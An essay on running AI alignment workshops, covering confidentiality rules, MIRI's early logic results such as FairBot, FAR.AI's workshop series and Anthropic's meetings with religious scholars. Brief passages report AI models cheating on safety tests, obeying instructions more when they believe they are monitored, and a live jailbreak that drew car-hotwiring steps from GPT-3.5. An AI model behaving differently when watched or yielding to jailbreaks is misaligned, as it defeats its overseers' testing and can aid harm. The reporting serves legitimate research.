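The Chatham House Rule, which is meant to protect speakers from blame, lets her put the lemma in her paper but not name the guest who proved it. If she prints it without comment, readers will assume that she proved it. She can write that another workshop participant did, but the guest still gets no credit. Anyone who later sees the lemma under the guest's name could even think that the guest took it from her.

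CHAI's 2023 rule starts from the same position, but she may name the guest with explicit permission. If the guest would rather stay anonymous, she again thanks an unnamed participant, but this time the guest has chosen it.

In Seoul, the coffee break was off the record, like everything else at the venue. If the policy covered only reporting, she could use the lemma and follow her field's normal customs. If it covered any publication, she needed the guest's explicit confirmation before printing it. Asking to use the lemma only "on background" would have been a mistake, because she could then have printed it but not credited the guest.

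The usual remedy is to ask the guest for permission to cite the lemma as a personal communication, the citation form for things an author learned privately. The Chatham House Rule contains no exception for consent, but organisers have treated consent as sufficient. The 2026 Ashby Workshops, a series of AI meetings, followed the Rule, yet Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) quoted people who had explicitly agreed. She should still avoid naming the workshop alongside the guest unless the guest has also agreed to that, because it would reveal that the guest attended.

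It is best to ask while both people are still at the workshop, then confirm by email with the lemma and the proposed acknowledgement written out. The guest may want something else, such as joint authorship or a few weeks to post the result first. A personal communication gives readers nothing to check, so the paper still needs a proof, and she needs permission if the proof is the guest's. Even if she finds her own proof, she still owes the guest some credit, because knowing that the statement is true, and that it is the one she needs, may have saved her months.

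But the guest might say no, wanting to finish a longer paper before anyone else uses the lemma. Under the Chatham House Rule or CHAI's rule, she could go ahead anyway. Her colleagues might think badly of her, but she would not have broken the workshop's rule.

### The Gordon Research Conferences

The Gordon Research Conferences, a series in the natural sciences, restrict what guests may repeat. The chemist Neil Gordon started them at Johns Hopkins University in 1931, and there are now about 300 conferences, each on a narrow topic. According to Frontiers of Science, a history of the series, the organisers had by 1937 formally announced a policy against recording or publicly citing what people presented.

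Under the current rule in Gordon Research Conferences' *Policies*, anything a participant presents in a talk, a poster session or a discussion is a "private communication" from that person. Nobody may quote or publish it without the person's written approval. Recording talks and photographing slides or posters also require written consent, and the restrictions extend to blogs and social media. Everyone must accept these terms to attend.

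The mathematician would therefore need written approval before printing the lemma. Once she had it, she could name the guest, but the organisers would ask her not to mention the conference. The Chatham House Rule has nearly the opposite effect, since it would let her mention the meeting but not name the guest. The Gordon policy doesn't fully settle whether she may work on the idea without publishing anything. Its text restricts public use, but Frischmann and colleagues describe the policy as covering non-use as well as non-disclosure.

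The Chatham House Rule protects people whose employer or government might object to a remark, while the Gordon rule protects people whose competitors might publish first. Amanda Grannas, a chemist at Villanova University, told Frischmann and colleagues that she had presented early data at Gordon conferences. She said she would not do so at the American Chemical Society's national meeting, which draws 12,000 to 15,000 people, because she knew of researchers whose ideas others had taken there.

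Enforcement at Gordon conferences depends mostly on reputation. Participants can report an offender to the chair, who may decline to invite that person again, and Grannas said the scientific community would blackball anyone who recorded or scooped a colleague. This probably works best where the same few people meet repeatedly and expect to need each other. A speaker's request carries less weight elsewhere. In *An Ethical Code for Conferences*, Frommer describes asking an audience not to photograph unpublished work and seeing several phones raised five minutes into the talk. The people put them down when he repeated the request but were recording again ten minutes later.

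An alignment workshop for company staff and academics may need both kinds of protection. The organiser could keep CHAI's 2023 wording and add a sentence asking guests not to publish anyone's unpublished result without that person's agreement. People would still be free to discuss and develop ideas, and the person who had an idea would decide when it is published and under whose name.

None of these rules stops participants from learning things they should not know. If an engineer describes a method for making models more capable, a rival's employee can remember it, and the Chatham House Rule allows them to use it. Organisers who worry about this have to limit what people say. Guest and colleagues suggest setting guidelines against sharing technical specifics and inviting people likely to follow them. The *AI Safety Frontier Lab Coordination Workshop*, an invitation-only meeting in New York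 for staff of leading AI companies and independent safety researchers, combined the Chatham House Rule with a request to discuss frameworks and protocols and leave out proprietary details.

### Whether the rules make people more candid

Organisers adopt these rules because they expect people to speak more openly under them. That is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it by comparing similar meetings with and without such a rule. Researchers have studied collaboration at Gordon conferences, but that doesn't show whether such a rule makes people speak more openly.

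The chapter by Frischmann and colleagues is the closest work on the rules themselves. They interviewed leaders and participants at Chatham House, the Gordon conferences and a technical advisory group on broadband. Jason Livingood, a Comcast vice president who took part in the broadband group, said he would be "in a lot of hot water professionally" if someone repeated his disagreements with his employer. They concluded that confidentiality builds trust, and that people would otherwise censor themselves. But they talked to people who run these meetings or choose to attend them, and had no comparison group. They acknowledged that interviews are limited evidence and suggested surveying participants.

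Researchers have better data on the related question of what happens when a private meeting becomes public. The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. In 1993 its chair, Alan Greenspan, opposed releasing transcripts of its meetings, telling Congress that the candid exchange of views would probably disappear. The committee compromised by releasing them after five years. LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017) recounts that the researchers Meade and Stasavage compared the three years before the change with the three years after and found that members became less likely to dissent from the chair.

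*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used software to analyse the language of the meetings around the same change. It found evidence of two effects that theory predicts. Members conform, avoiding remarks that might look foolish later, and they prepare more carefully because they expect outsiders to judge them. An earlier summary of the work, *Greater transparency at the Fed* (2015), described the debate as better informed but sterile. The LSE article reaches a more favourable conclusion about transparency, as its title indicates.

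In a laboratory experiment reported in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes studied how people who want to appear competent behave in committees under three levels of transparency. Hansen and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence of conformity. Fehrler and Hughes also note that Greenspan expected honest discussion to move into private meetings beforehand. If he was right, transcripts could make a committee look less candid than its members were.

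These results are some evidence that people speak differently when the public will learn who said what, but they are weak evidence of how much difference a workshop rule makes. The committee's members met regularly, voted on decisions and knew that historians would read every word under their names. No alignment organiser proposes anything like that. Organisers usually choose between forms of confidentiality, such as CHAI's rule and FAR.AI's, and there is no evidence that the stricter one produces franker conversation. An organiser who sets the rule session by session, as the AI Security Forum did, could test this by randomly assigning similar discussions to different rules and then asking participants anonymously what they had held back.

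## Running a small research workshop

Rules about repeating remarks matter less at a mathematics workshop, where anyone can check a proof without knowing whose it is. The harder tasks are finding a proof in a week and writing it up afterwards. Papers, posts and public comments from MIRI's workshops of 2012 to 2014 let an outsider follow several results from the original question to the finished text.

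### The starting problem

Much of the work at these workshops concerned how a reasoner can trust its own reasoning, or that of a successor built on the same principles. Logicians study such questions with formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a machine to check every proof. A standard example is Peano Arithmetic, which deals with the whole numbers. Systems at least this strong can encode their own proofs as numbers, so they can express statements such as "this system contains a proof of S".

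In 1955 the logician M. H. Löb published a theorem showing that if a system proves "if this system can prove S, then S is true" for some statement S, it also proves S itself. A consistent system therefore can't prove that sentence for every S, even though doing so would seem harmless. For example, if it proved "if this system can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 is true", it would also prove 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent.

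Löb's argument uses a self-referential sentence, L, which means "if L is provable, then S is true". If the system proves L, it can also prove that L is provable, and the two together give S. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then S is provable". Together with the assumption "if S is provable, then S is true", this gives "if L is provable, then S is true", which is L. The system has therefore proved L, so it can also prove S.

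MIRI cared about this because AI systems might rewrite themselves. Suppose an AI acts only after proving that an action is safe, and wants to replace itself with a faster version that follows the same rule. It cannot check every proof the new version will find in advance, so it needs to prove a general principle that whatever the new version proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem prevents this if both versions use the same axioms. The AI could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could only approve one with still weaker axioms, and so on. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle.

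One reader of MIRI's early work doubted that people needed to solve this in advance, arguing that a capable AI would want to protect its goals and so would not rewrite itself until it had found its own solution. Another replied that people might build systems that modify themselves well in practice before anyone understands why, and that a system nobody understands is fairly likely to do something its builders did not want. That is a good reason to want a theory of self-trust, but a weaker reason to study AI systems that decide by formal proof, since the systems people build may work quite differently.

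### One week and one extra day

Christiano came to the November 2012 workshop with an idea that began from a related limit, Tarski's theorem, which says that a sufficiently expressive language cannot contain its own word for "true". If it did, someone could write "this sentence is not true", which leads to a contradiction whether it is true or false. Christiano proposed using probabilities instead. A system that could not identify which of its own sentences were true might still be able to describe accurately how probable each one was.

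According to Yudkowsky's March 2013 post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the four participants spent the week proving that successive versions of the idea either could not work or would not help with self-modifying AI. A day after the workshop was supposed to end, they found a version that looked workable.

Yudkowsky thought that without a practical goal the group would have produced only more impossibility results. He hoped the story would interest mathematicians in MIRI's research, so he had a reason to tell it this way. The timing is still a useful lesson for organisers, because if all four had flown home on the planned last day, they might have left with a list of failed attempts.

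### The reflection principle

The result concerns a function P that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language. P must be coherent, meaning that one can weight the possible mathematical worlds, which logicians call models, so that the probability of a sentence φ is the total weight of the worlds where φ is true. Contradictions then have probability 0 and logical truths probability 1. P must also assign probability 1 to the axioms of a chosen theory, such as standard set theory.

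The language includes a symbol for P, so some of its sentences are about probabilities, including their own. Coherence alone does not make these sentences accurate. P could assign φ a probability of 1 and also assign probability 1 to a sentence saying that φ's probability is less than 1. The group therefore added a reflection principle. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

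In words, if the probability of φ lies strictly between two fractions, P assigns probability 1 to the sentence that says so.

A sentence G that means "P(G) < 1/2" shows how this avoids the old paradox.

- Suppose P(G) is above 1/2, say 0.6. It lies between 1/2 and 2, so "1/2 < P(G) < 2" has probability 1. But that sentence contradicts G, so G has probability 0, not 0.6.
- Suppose P(G) is below 1/2, say 0.4. It lies between −1 and 1/2, so "−1 < P(G) < 1/2" has probability 1. But that sentence implies G, so G has probability 1, not 0.4.

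The only value left is 1/2, which causes no contradiction. By the principle, P assigns probability 1 to "0.499 < P(G) < 0.501", and to the same sentence with any closer pair of fractions on either side of 1/2. But the principle doesn't determine whether P(G) is slightly below 1/2, which would make G true. P assigns that possibility probability 1/2.

Someone outside P can see that G is false, because P(G) is exactly 1/2, not less. P is therefore slightly wrong about itself, by an amount smaller than any fraction. Nate Soares, then at Google, explains in *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* why some error is necessary. If the principle also ran in the other direction, P would assign probability 1 to a statement about its own probabilities only when the statement was accurate. A sentence meaning "my probability is less than 1" would then have probability less than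 1 exactly when its probability was equal to 1, which is impossible.

The group still had to prove that a function meeting all these conditions exists. For any coherent P, some coherent functions assign probability 1 to every true statement of the form "a < P(φ) < b", but P itself may not be one of them. The group used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology, to show that at least one P does assign probability 1 to all such statements about itself, so it describes its own probabilities correctly apart from the tiny error.

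### What the theorem does not deliver

The proof shows that P exists but gives no way to calculate it. A reply in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that no program could calculate it exactly. Such a program would have to assign more than 1/2 to every theorem of Peano Arithmetic and less than 1/2 to every sentence that Peano Arithmetic refutes, which no program can do.

The theorem also did not remove the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky wrote that this would take a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it. Christiano also pointed out in the same discussion that P assigns probability 1 to each case of the reflection principle, but probability 0 to the general statement that the principle always holds. An AI deciding whether to approve a successor needs a general statement of this kind, because it cannot check the successor's future proofs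 one at a time.

A reader found another difficulty by applying the theory to a bet. Let G be the sentence "P(G) < 0.1", so that P(G) must be 0.1. An agent can take a payment of 5 or choose a gamble that pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true. The gamble should be worth 10 × 0.9 = 9. But suppose P assigns probability 0 to the agent choosing the gamble. The principle then allows P to assign G a probability above 50% conditional on the agent gambling. The gamble now appears to be worth less than 5, so the agent takes the 5, and the assigned probability of 0 turns out to be correct. The reader concluded that an agent would need a further rule for choosing which P to use.

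### Two programs that read each other's code

MIRI planned the April 2013 workshop in two parts. All 12 participants would work together for the first nine days, and the original four would continue alone for another 13 days. MIRI reported the most progress in three areas: Christiano's work on probability and truth, Benya Fallenstein's approach to the Löbian obstacle, and Patrick LaVictoire's work on cooperation between programs.

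The third led to the paper *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the usual prediction is that both will defect. In the paper's version, the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code before choosing.

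Earlier researchers had found one way for such programs to cooperate, in which each program checks whether its opponent's code is identical to its own, cooperates if it is, and defects otherwise. This is safe but fragile. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch, another April guest, notes that adding a comment to one copy would make the other defect against it. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if the opponent does the same, each simulation contains another and neither finishes.

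A program called FairBot avoids both problems. It searches for a proof in Peano Arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if one exists and defects otherwise. The outcome when two FairBots meet is not obvious, since each one's choice depends on what can be proved about the other's. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates".

1. If A is provable, the second program finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
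2. If "A and B" is provable, then each half is provable, so A and B are both true.
3. Step 2 has the form "if S is provable, then S is true", where S is "A and B". Peano Arithmetic can prove this from the programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic therefore proves "A and B". Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

The theorem that prevents a reasoner from proving its own reasoning sound also lets these programs cooperate. Whether they cooperate depends on which proof they search for. By the same argument, two programs that cooperated by default, and defected only if they found a proof that the other would defect, would both defect.

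The second FairBot can be written differently from the first, or in another programming language. If Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it. However, it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it would do better by defecting. Barasz and colleagues saw this as a weakness, so they designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects before it cooperates.

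| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a rewritten copy | Against "always cooperate" | Against "always defect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-matching program | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

PrudentBot looks for the second proof in a stronger system, Peano Arithmetic plus an axiom saying that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. It needs the extra axiom because of the Löbian obstacle. FairBot defects against "always defect" only because Peano Arithmetic contains no false proof that this opponent cooperates. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that it contains no such proof, so without the axiom PrudentBot could not prove that FairBot defects.

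Barasz and colleagues said they had not shown that intelligent agents would cooperate in real dilemmas. Their programs exchange source code with perfect reliability, and even versions with a limit on proof length might need impractically long computations. No program is best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except that program. The paper also left open the case of three or more players, who might have to agree on how to divide a prize.

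Some of this work predates the workshop. Vladimir Slepnev had already proved in an unpublished draft that two FairBots cooperate, and LaVictoire had worked on the subject before April. The paper added PrudentBot and a general theory of programs that decide by looking for proofs about each other. Six of the 12 workshop participants co-wrote the paper, and the other six are thanked in it for comments.

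Later papers have continued to draw on the work. Critch's 2016 paper extended it to programs that can search only for proofs of limited length. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites both papers, and an appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses FairBot and the argument from Löb's theorem to derive cooperation.

### Learning from examples in arithmetic

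In July 2013, eight people spent a week on related problems, and their main result was negative. Will Sawin of Princeton and Abram Demski of the University of Southern California studied how a reasoner should assign probabilities to arithmetic statements it has not proved.

A Π1 statement is a claim that every number passes a test that a computer can finish. For example, "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" is a Π1 statement because a computer can check any given even number. If a Π1 statement is true, a reasoner that checks more and more cases should presumably assign it a probability that approaches 1.

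Π2 statements have one more layer. They have the form "for every number, there is another number that passes a test with it." An example is "However far you count, there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2." Checking single cases is harder, because a long search that finds nothing does not show that no such number exists.

According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), Sawin and Demski proved that a computable method that learns every true Π1 statement from examples in the way described, and meets some plausible conditions of coherence, will assign arbitrarily low probabilities to some short, true Π2 statements. It will therefore become almost certain that some true statements are false. A designer who wants to avoid this error has to give up one of the method's other properties.

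### What the format needed

A week was barely enough for one hard problem. The November 2012 group needed an extra day even though it had only four people and began with an idea. MIRI thought the July workshop achieved less per day than April's, although July's was smaller and had a narrower subject. July's problems may have been harder, but the opening tutorials probably also contributed, since they took up to two days of a one-week meeting but less than a tenth of April's three weeks.

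Participants also had to stay until the end. Most of the April group left early because of scheduling conflicts, and someone who leaves while an argument is still being worked out can do little to repair it when it fails. An organiser might do better to invite six people who can stay to the end than twelve who overlap for a few days.

The December 2013 workshop had thirteen people, which is presumably close to the most who can follow the same proof at a whiteboard. A group as large as April's could also work on several problems at once. MIRI's first workshop was its smallest and still produced a good result, so ten people are not required. A larger group mainly adds knowledge of neighbouring subjects and chances to catch mistakes.

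A group with shared background spends less time on definitions. The reflection result uses logic, probability and topology, which is too much to teach in two days. MIRI had published a list of recommended courses, and Soares studied several of the textbooks before attending a workshop in December 2013. By MIRI's account, he could not have taken part without that preparation.

Inviting people from too narrow a range of backgrounds also causes problems. MIRI's participants were almost all under 30 and had published little. MIRI had found earlier academic work related to every problem Yudkowsky had described, and it concluded that it needed more experienced people, who would know such work, productive research methods and how to write for peer review.

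A clearly stated problem helps because the group can tell when an attempt has failed. Christiano's idea came with a demanding test: find a P that satisfies the principle, or derive a contradiction. This let the group reject several versions in a week. The September 2013 workshop on decision theory instead spent part of its time looking for "well-posed problems". Its output was more scattered and included new toy puzzles and some progress on formalising one decision theory. Finding good problems is useful work, but a group should know beforehand that this is its goal.

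Returning participants carried unfinished work from one meeting to the next and continued it in between, so workshops did not have to start again with the tutorials. Fallenstein attended four workshops in 2013. Several results from the December workshop built on results from July and November, and on research done between the meetings, which MIRI credits to Christiano, Fallenstein and others.

### How the format failed

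The most common problem was slow publication after a workshop. The draft paper on reflection, "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", appeared on 22 March 2013, four months after the workshop. Sawin and Demski wrote their report in July 2013, but MIRI did not release it until December 2014. MIRI did not explain the delay when it announced the report, though a public debate in July 2013 about withholding a result may have contributed.

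Other results are harder to trace. The April group found an improved reflection principle, and September's participants had several results on decision theory. In its list of workshops, MIRI still describes both sets of results as being written up. It describes the report from the July 2013 workshop the same way, although it released that report in 2014, so it evidently stopped updating these entries. The April and September results may also have appeared somewhere, but an outsider has no easy way to find out.

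Writing was slow partly because the few people who did the research also did the writing. Yudkowsky brought a draft on the Löbian obstacle to the April workshop, revised it heavily after discussions there and published it in June. The paper took about two months of researchers' time. MIRI then tried having Yudkowsky explain a different problem informally in a Facebook group while Robby Bensinger and others turned the explanation into readable posts. This can work well for describing a problem, but writing up a proof usually requires someone who can repair it when a step turns out to be wrong.

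When nobody has written up a result, few people have checked it. In early 2013 MIRI announced that the November workshop had produced a probabilistic set theory in which any property defines a set, an assumption that leads to paradox in ordinary set theory. But in his March post, Yudkowsky wrote that this part "could easily not work out at all". MIRI promised a paper on it in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), but the list of 2013 research it published the following February didn't include one.

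The reflection paper shows how much readers can contribute. One reader soon noticed that the main theorem, as printed, was trivial because it covered only sentences that did not mention P, so a function that assigned only 0 and 1 could satisfy it. The proof did establish the stronger result, but the printed theorem was missing a single mark after the letter L. Christiano thanked the reader for catching what everyone else seemed to have missed, and the group corrected the draft within days.

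Newcomers had trouble following the work even in writing. Soares wrote his walkthrough on his second reading of the reflection paper, and still could only sketch the existence proof because he did not know enough topology. Strong researchers whom MIRI hoped to work with often complained that its writing was not formal enough, or took more effort to understand than they were willing to spend. The workshops introduced about 35 people to problems they had not known well, but MIRI said this led to less independent research than it had hoped.

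The workshops also depended heavily on whoever brought the central idea. MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013), which introduces a talk Christiano gave at Harvard, credits the approach to him and its development to a series of workshops. Each of April's three most successful problems was likewise associated with one person. The other participants did essential work by finding flaws in early versions and fixing them, but they needed an initial idea to work on. If the person with the idea cannot come, or loses interest afterwards, the organiser may have no good substitute.

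Sometimes another participant sees a way forward that the group does not pursue at the time. Stuart Armstrong, one of the April guests, observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski later took this as a sign that much simpler results about trusting successors might be possible, and sketched some.

### Writing before everyone leaves

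Participants in MIRI's workshop of 14–20 December 2013, who included the mathematician John Baez, set aside time to write during the workshop and in the days just after it, while the work was fresh. MIRI made this change because earlier results had taken "quite a while" to become available even as drafts, as Fallenstein explained in *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, published the following week.

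They produced seven short reports. Fallenstein wrote three, and Jeremy Hahn, Soares, Nisan Stiennon and Yudkowsky wrote one each. Having a single author for each report probably helped, since nobody had to wait for colleagues to approve a text.

The workshop reports show how specific the work was. In one problem, a reasoner learns that exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10^100 have some property, but not which ones. Asked about a particular number in that range, it should answer 90%. Demski's method, the best then available for assigning such probabilities, gave about 50% for some large numbers with short descriptions. The method builds a random theory one sentence at a time and tends to reach simple sentences early, so it can decide whether such a number has the property by something like a coin toss before the 90% figure has much effect.

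Other reports returned to the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein described an endless sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next one consistent, so successors could keep losing mathematical strength without ever running out of it. In another report, Fallenstein found that strength still decreased in one version of the approach from April. Yudkowsky's report on the "procrastination paradox" gave a reason for an agent not to trust its successors too much. An agent that has to press a button at some point can put it off because it reasons that its successor will press it, and if every successor reasons the same way, the button never gets pressed.

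Fallenstein called the reports "quick and somewhat dirty", and hurried reports can easily contain mistakes. But they give other people something to correct, and they record who had the idea and what the group had already tried. A full paper can come later if the result holds up. An organiser who wants to copy the practice should set aside time for writing and name an author for each result before people leave, because participants who are close to a proof rarely stop to write.

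## Running a large meeting, and what changes when AI laboratories host it

Organisers of large meetings build the days around talks, because 80 people can't work through a proof together at a whiteboard. The San Francisco Alignment Workshop in February 2023 had 80 guests, and 25 people gave seven main talks and 19 lightning talks. If the guest count includes the speakers, nearly a third of attendees gave a talk.

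Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, opened the meeting with remarks on the possibility of AGI. Some of the main talks explained the danger, such as Christiano's on how misalignment could lead to an AI takeover. Others introduced methods. Leike spoke about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and Chris Olah about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network.

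The lightning talks included speakers who saw the subject differently. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued that more intelligent agents behave less coherently, which is hard to reconcile with the fear of an AI that relentlessly pursues one goal. Boaz Barak recommended focusing on the medium term.

Guests questioned, interrupted and argued with speakers throughout, and the recordings the organisers later released include these exchanges. Interruptions are useful when a talk rests on a contested premise, because a listener who rejects it can say so before the speaker builds on it. Other guests also learn who shares their doubts. But interruptions take time from a short programme and favour confident people, since someone new to alignment may not want to challenge OpenAI's chief scientist in front of 78 colleagues.

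### Eight workshops

FAR.AI kept the mix of longer and shorter talks when it took over as host. It has held five of the eight workshops alongside NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the three main machine-learning conferences. The attendance figures below come from the organisers, and the last column gives only what they have published about each programme.

| Date | Place | People | Attached conference | Programme |
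|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27–28 February 2023 | San Francisco | 80 | None named | 7 main talks, 19 lightning talks |
| 10–11 December 2023 | New Orleans | 149 | NeurIPS | Keynote, 12 presentations, 25 lightning talks |
| 21 July 2024 | Vienna | 129 | ICML | 11 invited speakers, 12 lightning talks |
| 24–25 October 2024 | Santa Cruz, California | 160 | None named | Several tracks, at least 16 lightning talks |
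| 23 April 2025 | Singapore | Over 150 | ICLR | Over 40 presentations, including 20 lightning talks |
| 1–2 December 2025 | San Diego | Over 300 | NeurIPS | At least 36 speakers |
| 2–3 March 2026 | London | Over 200 | None named | 3 opening and keynote talks, 12 main talks, 19 lightning talks |
| 6 July 2026 | Seoul | Nearly 200 | ICML | 2 panels, at least 16 talks |

The three workshops not held alongside a conference all lasted two days, while three of the other five lasted one day. Guests who fly in just for a workshop probably want it to last more than a day, and guests with a long conference ahead of them may not have time for a second day.

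The programme has also come to include government officials. No speaker in San Francisco appears to have come from a government body, but *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) lists two officials from the European Union's AI Office. Both spoke about the code of practice under the EU's AI law, and one covered its implementation and where safety researchers could strengthen it.

Repeating the workshop lets speakers return to a problem as the evidence changes. In San Francisco, Ajeya Cotra argued that "situational awareness", a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, makes safety hard to measure. Ten months later in New Orleans, Owain Evans warned that future models might cheat on safety tests by using facts learned in training, although GPT-4 still struggled to do this. In December 2025, Marius Hobbhahn told the San Diego workshop that models' awareness of being tested was becoming a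 problem. In London, Vincent Conitzer proposed using ideas from game theory to make tests indistinguishable from real use.

Lu Wang then presented measurements in Seoul. According to FAR.AI's account of the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, Wang found that models obeyed a developer's instruction more often when they believed someone was monitoring them, and that the gap grew as the stated chance of monitoring rose. Someone who attended all the workshops could have heard researchers predict this difficulty and later report measurements of it, although the workshops did not necessarily cause any of this research.

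### What each part of the day is good for

A keynote presents one argument to everyone at the meeting, and it can include advice that seldom fits into a research paper. *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (Tan, 2024) reports that Nicholas Carlini looked back on a decade of research into adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to make a model fail. Researchers had written thousands of papers and made little progress. Carlini urged alignment researchers to choose their problems carefully and develop good ways to evaluate solutions, or they could waste years in the same way.

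Talks also allow demonstrations. In New Orleans, according to the *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* account, Zico Kolter bypassed GPT-3.5's safeguards live on stage and had it explain how to hotwire a car. That probably persuaded some listeners faster than a table of success rates would have.

Panels are better for showing where people disagree. The speakers on one panel in Seoul worked in or with government AI bodies in several jurisdictions. Stephen Casper worried that countries were copying a few models of regulation before anyone knew what worked. Lisa Soder of the European AI Office was more comfortable with the convergence, since governments facing the same uncertainty had all decided to gather information, but she also warned against identical rules everywhere. Myuhng-Joo Kim of South Korea's AI safety institute wanted more agreement on what should trigger a mandatory safety evaluation.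 The panellists disagreed about the pace and detail of common rules, but much less about whether governments need evidence.

Lightning talks work best as advertisements for the speakers' projects. FAR.AI's *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) describes 20 talks of five minutes each, or only 100 minutes in total. A guest could hear about many projects and then look for the two or three people whose work mattered to them.

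Five minutes is too short to reconcile different findings, though. Two of the lightning talks in London concerned debate, a method in which AI models argue with each other to help a judge answer correctly. Konstantinos Voudouris reported that debate can backfire when the debaters exploit a judge's systematic biases. Rory Greig reported that debate can make models less able to manipulate the judge that scores them in training. Both may be right, since the results could depend on the judge and the task. Finding out whether they do would take a longer conversation between the two speakers and anyone else who has run such experiments.

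Organisers have several ways to make time for that conversation. San Diego had breakout discussions, and Singapore had office hours. In Santa Cruz, the evenings were for open dialogues, according to *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024). In one, guests discussed whether the field's current mix of safety research was sufficient. In another, they looked back at SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed the month before. These subjects suit discussion because nobody has a finished result to present and many guests know part of the answer.

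One-on-ones are for questions that interest only two people, or that one of them would rather not ask in public. Lim recounts that FAR.AI strongly encouraged guests in London to use Swapcard, an app that listed everyone attending. Such an app helps newcomers most, because established researchers already know whom they want to see and can email them. It also tends to fill the day with planned meetings, so organisers need to leave some free time for chance ones.

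FAR.AI has also run open events alongside the closed ones. More than 500 people came to the evening social in New Orleans, so at least 350 had not been at the workshop. About 250 came to the open social in Vienna, and nearly 100 stayed for an unconference the next day, an informal meeting where participants usually propose the sessions. It had 18 lightning talks, six more than the invitation-only day. An open social lets uninvited people meet the guests, but they still miss the workshop discussions. An unconference makes up for more of that because people can present their own work.

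### What a bigger room costs

The share of guests who speak has fallen as the workshops have grown. It was about 31% in San Francisco, 17% in London and 12% in San Diego, although FAR.AI may not have listed every San Diego speaker. Most guests at the larger workshops therefore mainly listen, and those who don't speak are harder for other guests to find.

Guests at a large meeting also speak privately with a smaller share of the others. Someone who has ten one-on-ones in two days meets 13% of the other guests at a workshop of 80, but only 3% at a workshop of 300. Guests at the larger workshop have to choose more carefully whom to meet, and they will tend to choose people whose names they recognise. That makes it harder for an organiser to connect researchers from different fields.

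Each speaker also gets little time. If the presentations in Singapore ran one after another for eight hours, the longer ones had less than 20 minutes each, including questions and breaks. Organizers usually respond by running parallel tracks, as in Santa Cruz, but then nobody hears every talk and the guests no longer have a common set to discuss over dinner.

The biggest loss is the chance to finish a piece of work together. The four people at MIRI's first workshop spent a week on one idea and rejected version after version. A guest in Seoul heard about the geometry of concepts inside neural networks, biological benchmarks, Chinese open models and Korean law in a single day. This breadth is much more useful to someone choosing what to work on next, or to an official who needs to know which experts to call, than to someone stuck on a proof. An organiser who wants both could invite ten people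 to stay three more days to work on one question from the talks, which would cost far less than assembling them separately.

### When the laboratory sends the invitations

AI companies have some influence over FAR.AI's programmes through researchers who sit on its programme committees. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind was on the committee for the Vienna meeting, Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind for Santa Cruz, and Roger Grosse of Anthropic and the University of Toronto for San Diego. But each committee had five members, most of whom worked elsewhere. By contrast, a company that hosts its own meeting can decide who comes, what they discuss and what evidence they see.

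Anthropic's meetings with religious scholars and philosophers are a well-documented example. Anthropic held more than a dozen of them, according to an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for technologists interested in philosophy. The meetings were mainly about the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and in particular its "constitution", a long document describing the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have.

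Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who had spoken at the San Francisco workshop in 2023, led the effort. In 2025 he looked for a theologian who might be open-minded about whether AI could be conscious, and the philosopher Peter Singer helped him reach the Catholic bioethicist Charles Camosy. According to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, another guest received an email, and Anthropic found a third, a friend of a friend, by asking for names.

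On 30 and 31 March 2026, fifteen Christian scholars and leaders met at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. They were Catholics and Protestants from churches, universities and business. The Washington Post's *Can a chatbot have a soul?* (2026) reports that they discussed how Claude should respond to people who are grieving or at risk of self-harm, what attitude it should take to being shut down, and whether it could be called a "child of God". One participant said that the group spent most of its time in sessions with Anthropic's interpretability team. Brian Patrick Green, who teaches AI ethics at Santa Clara University, said that whether Claude was sentient was not a central question.

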